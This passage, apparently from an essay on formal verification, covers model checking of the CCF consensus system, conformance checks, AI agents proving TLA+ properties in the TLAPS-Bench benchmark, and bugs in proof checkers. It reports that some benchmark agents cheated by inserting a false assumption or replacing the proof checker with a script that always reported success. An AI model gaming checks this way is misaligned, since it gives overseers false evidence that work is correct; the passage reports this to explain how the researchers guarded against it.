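| A departing server could stop responding too early | Simulation, after making the model more realistic |

The voting bug arose because CCF counted votes across the old and new groups together, when a leader should need a majority in each. Suppose five new servers are replacing three old ones. The new servers are a majority of all eight, so they could elect a leader on their own, and two old servers that had not yet heard of the change could elect another. Microsoft's operators had always added or removed one server at a time, so the bug had never caused a failure.

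The bug involving rejections shows why the team needed both kinds of check. The records showed that the program could lower a counter that the model kept fixed. The team changed one line of the model to match the program, and simulation then found a 34-state counterexample. They turned this into a test, which confirmed the bug in the real program. Searching the original model would not have found the bug, and the mismatch alone did not show that the difference was dangerous.

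The existing tests had triggered the deletion bug, but their checks were too weak to detect it. The team's first fix for the early-confirmation bug passed every test and went into the code. Months later, after the team modelled that part of the program more precisely, simulation showed that the fix had introduced a new safety violation. The model also had mistakes, including safety violations that the real program did not have.

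Building the first version of this check took about two engineer-months, partly because the team had to extend the model checker. Applying it to a second model took about a week. The checks now run automatically as developers change the code.

A developer can also start with a counterexample from the model and try to reproduce it in the program. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a payment program for which a model checker predicted that an order could be marked as paid after a partial payment. When the researchers ran the unmodified program, it recorded charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid.

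*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes testing a permission system against its machine-checked specification with random inputs. On the 188th input, the specification allowed a command that the system refused, because two parts of the program used different names for the same permission. This mistake only blocked a legitimate action, but a similar mismatch could allow a forbidden one.

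If every record matches, the developer knows only that those runs fit the model. A step that the model leaves out, like key installation in Wi-Fi, can still cause a failure. Matching is also weak evidence for a model with probabilities. A model that gives a monitor a detection rate of 0.8 allows either a catch or a miss on each attempt, so a record of 100 misses in a row would match. The developer also needs to check the frequency of each outcome against the model's probabilities, and to repeat the check when the inputs change, since a learned component may perform differently on new inputs.

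### Cheaper proofs

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make formal verification cheap enough to use on much more software. On this view, a false step from a language model does little harm, because the proof checker will reject the proof and the model can try again.

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can prove properties of TLA+ models of real systems and protocols. For each property, an agent had to write a complete proof or find a counterexample. The best agent, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties in at least one of three attempts. The attempts cost about $330 in total, or roughly $11 per proved property. The agent proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps processors' memory caches consistent, but none for ZooKeeper, a widely used system for coordinating servers. An agent using GPT-6 Astra proved two of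 the ZooKeeper properties.

These 70 properties were a hard subset of a collection of 265, because Cheng and colleagues had set aside most of the others after AI agents proved them. The agents' main difficulty was finding an invariant strong enough to imply the property. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Proofs can cover cases that a search leaves out. While preparing the tasks, an agent found an error in a model of the database MongoDB. The model let a transaction that went through two routers read data as it stood at two different times. An earlier model check had missed this because it included only one router. If proofs take little effort, modellers can also add detail and prove the result again after each change.

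Proofs still need careful checking, because some agents in the benchmark tried to cheat. For example, some added a false assumption from which anything follows, or replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by locking the model and rechecking each proof in a fresh environment.

The checker itself can also be wrong. The serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the verifiers' cores, but Openwall (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean's core checker and an independent one both accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem.

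Even a perfect checker shows only that the property follows from the model, and the model may not match the running system. Verifying the code directly removes the possible mismatch between model and code, but the proof still depends on a specification and on assumptions about the network, the disk and other software.

A specification can also contain the mistake that a proof should rule out. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that if designers trust the wrong part of a system and write that assumption into the specification, a proof will confirm that the system follows the flawed design. When a proof fails, a team under pressure to release may weaken the specification until the proof passes. The paper recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

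AI agents now write specifications as well as proofs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check other software's answers. People and independent reviewers examined every specification and found defects, some of them in the published standards the agents had worked from.
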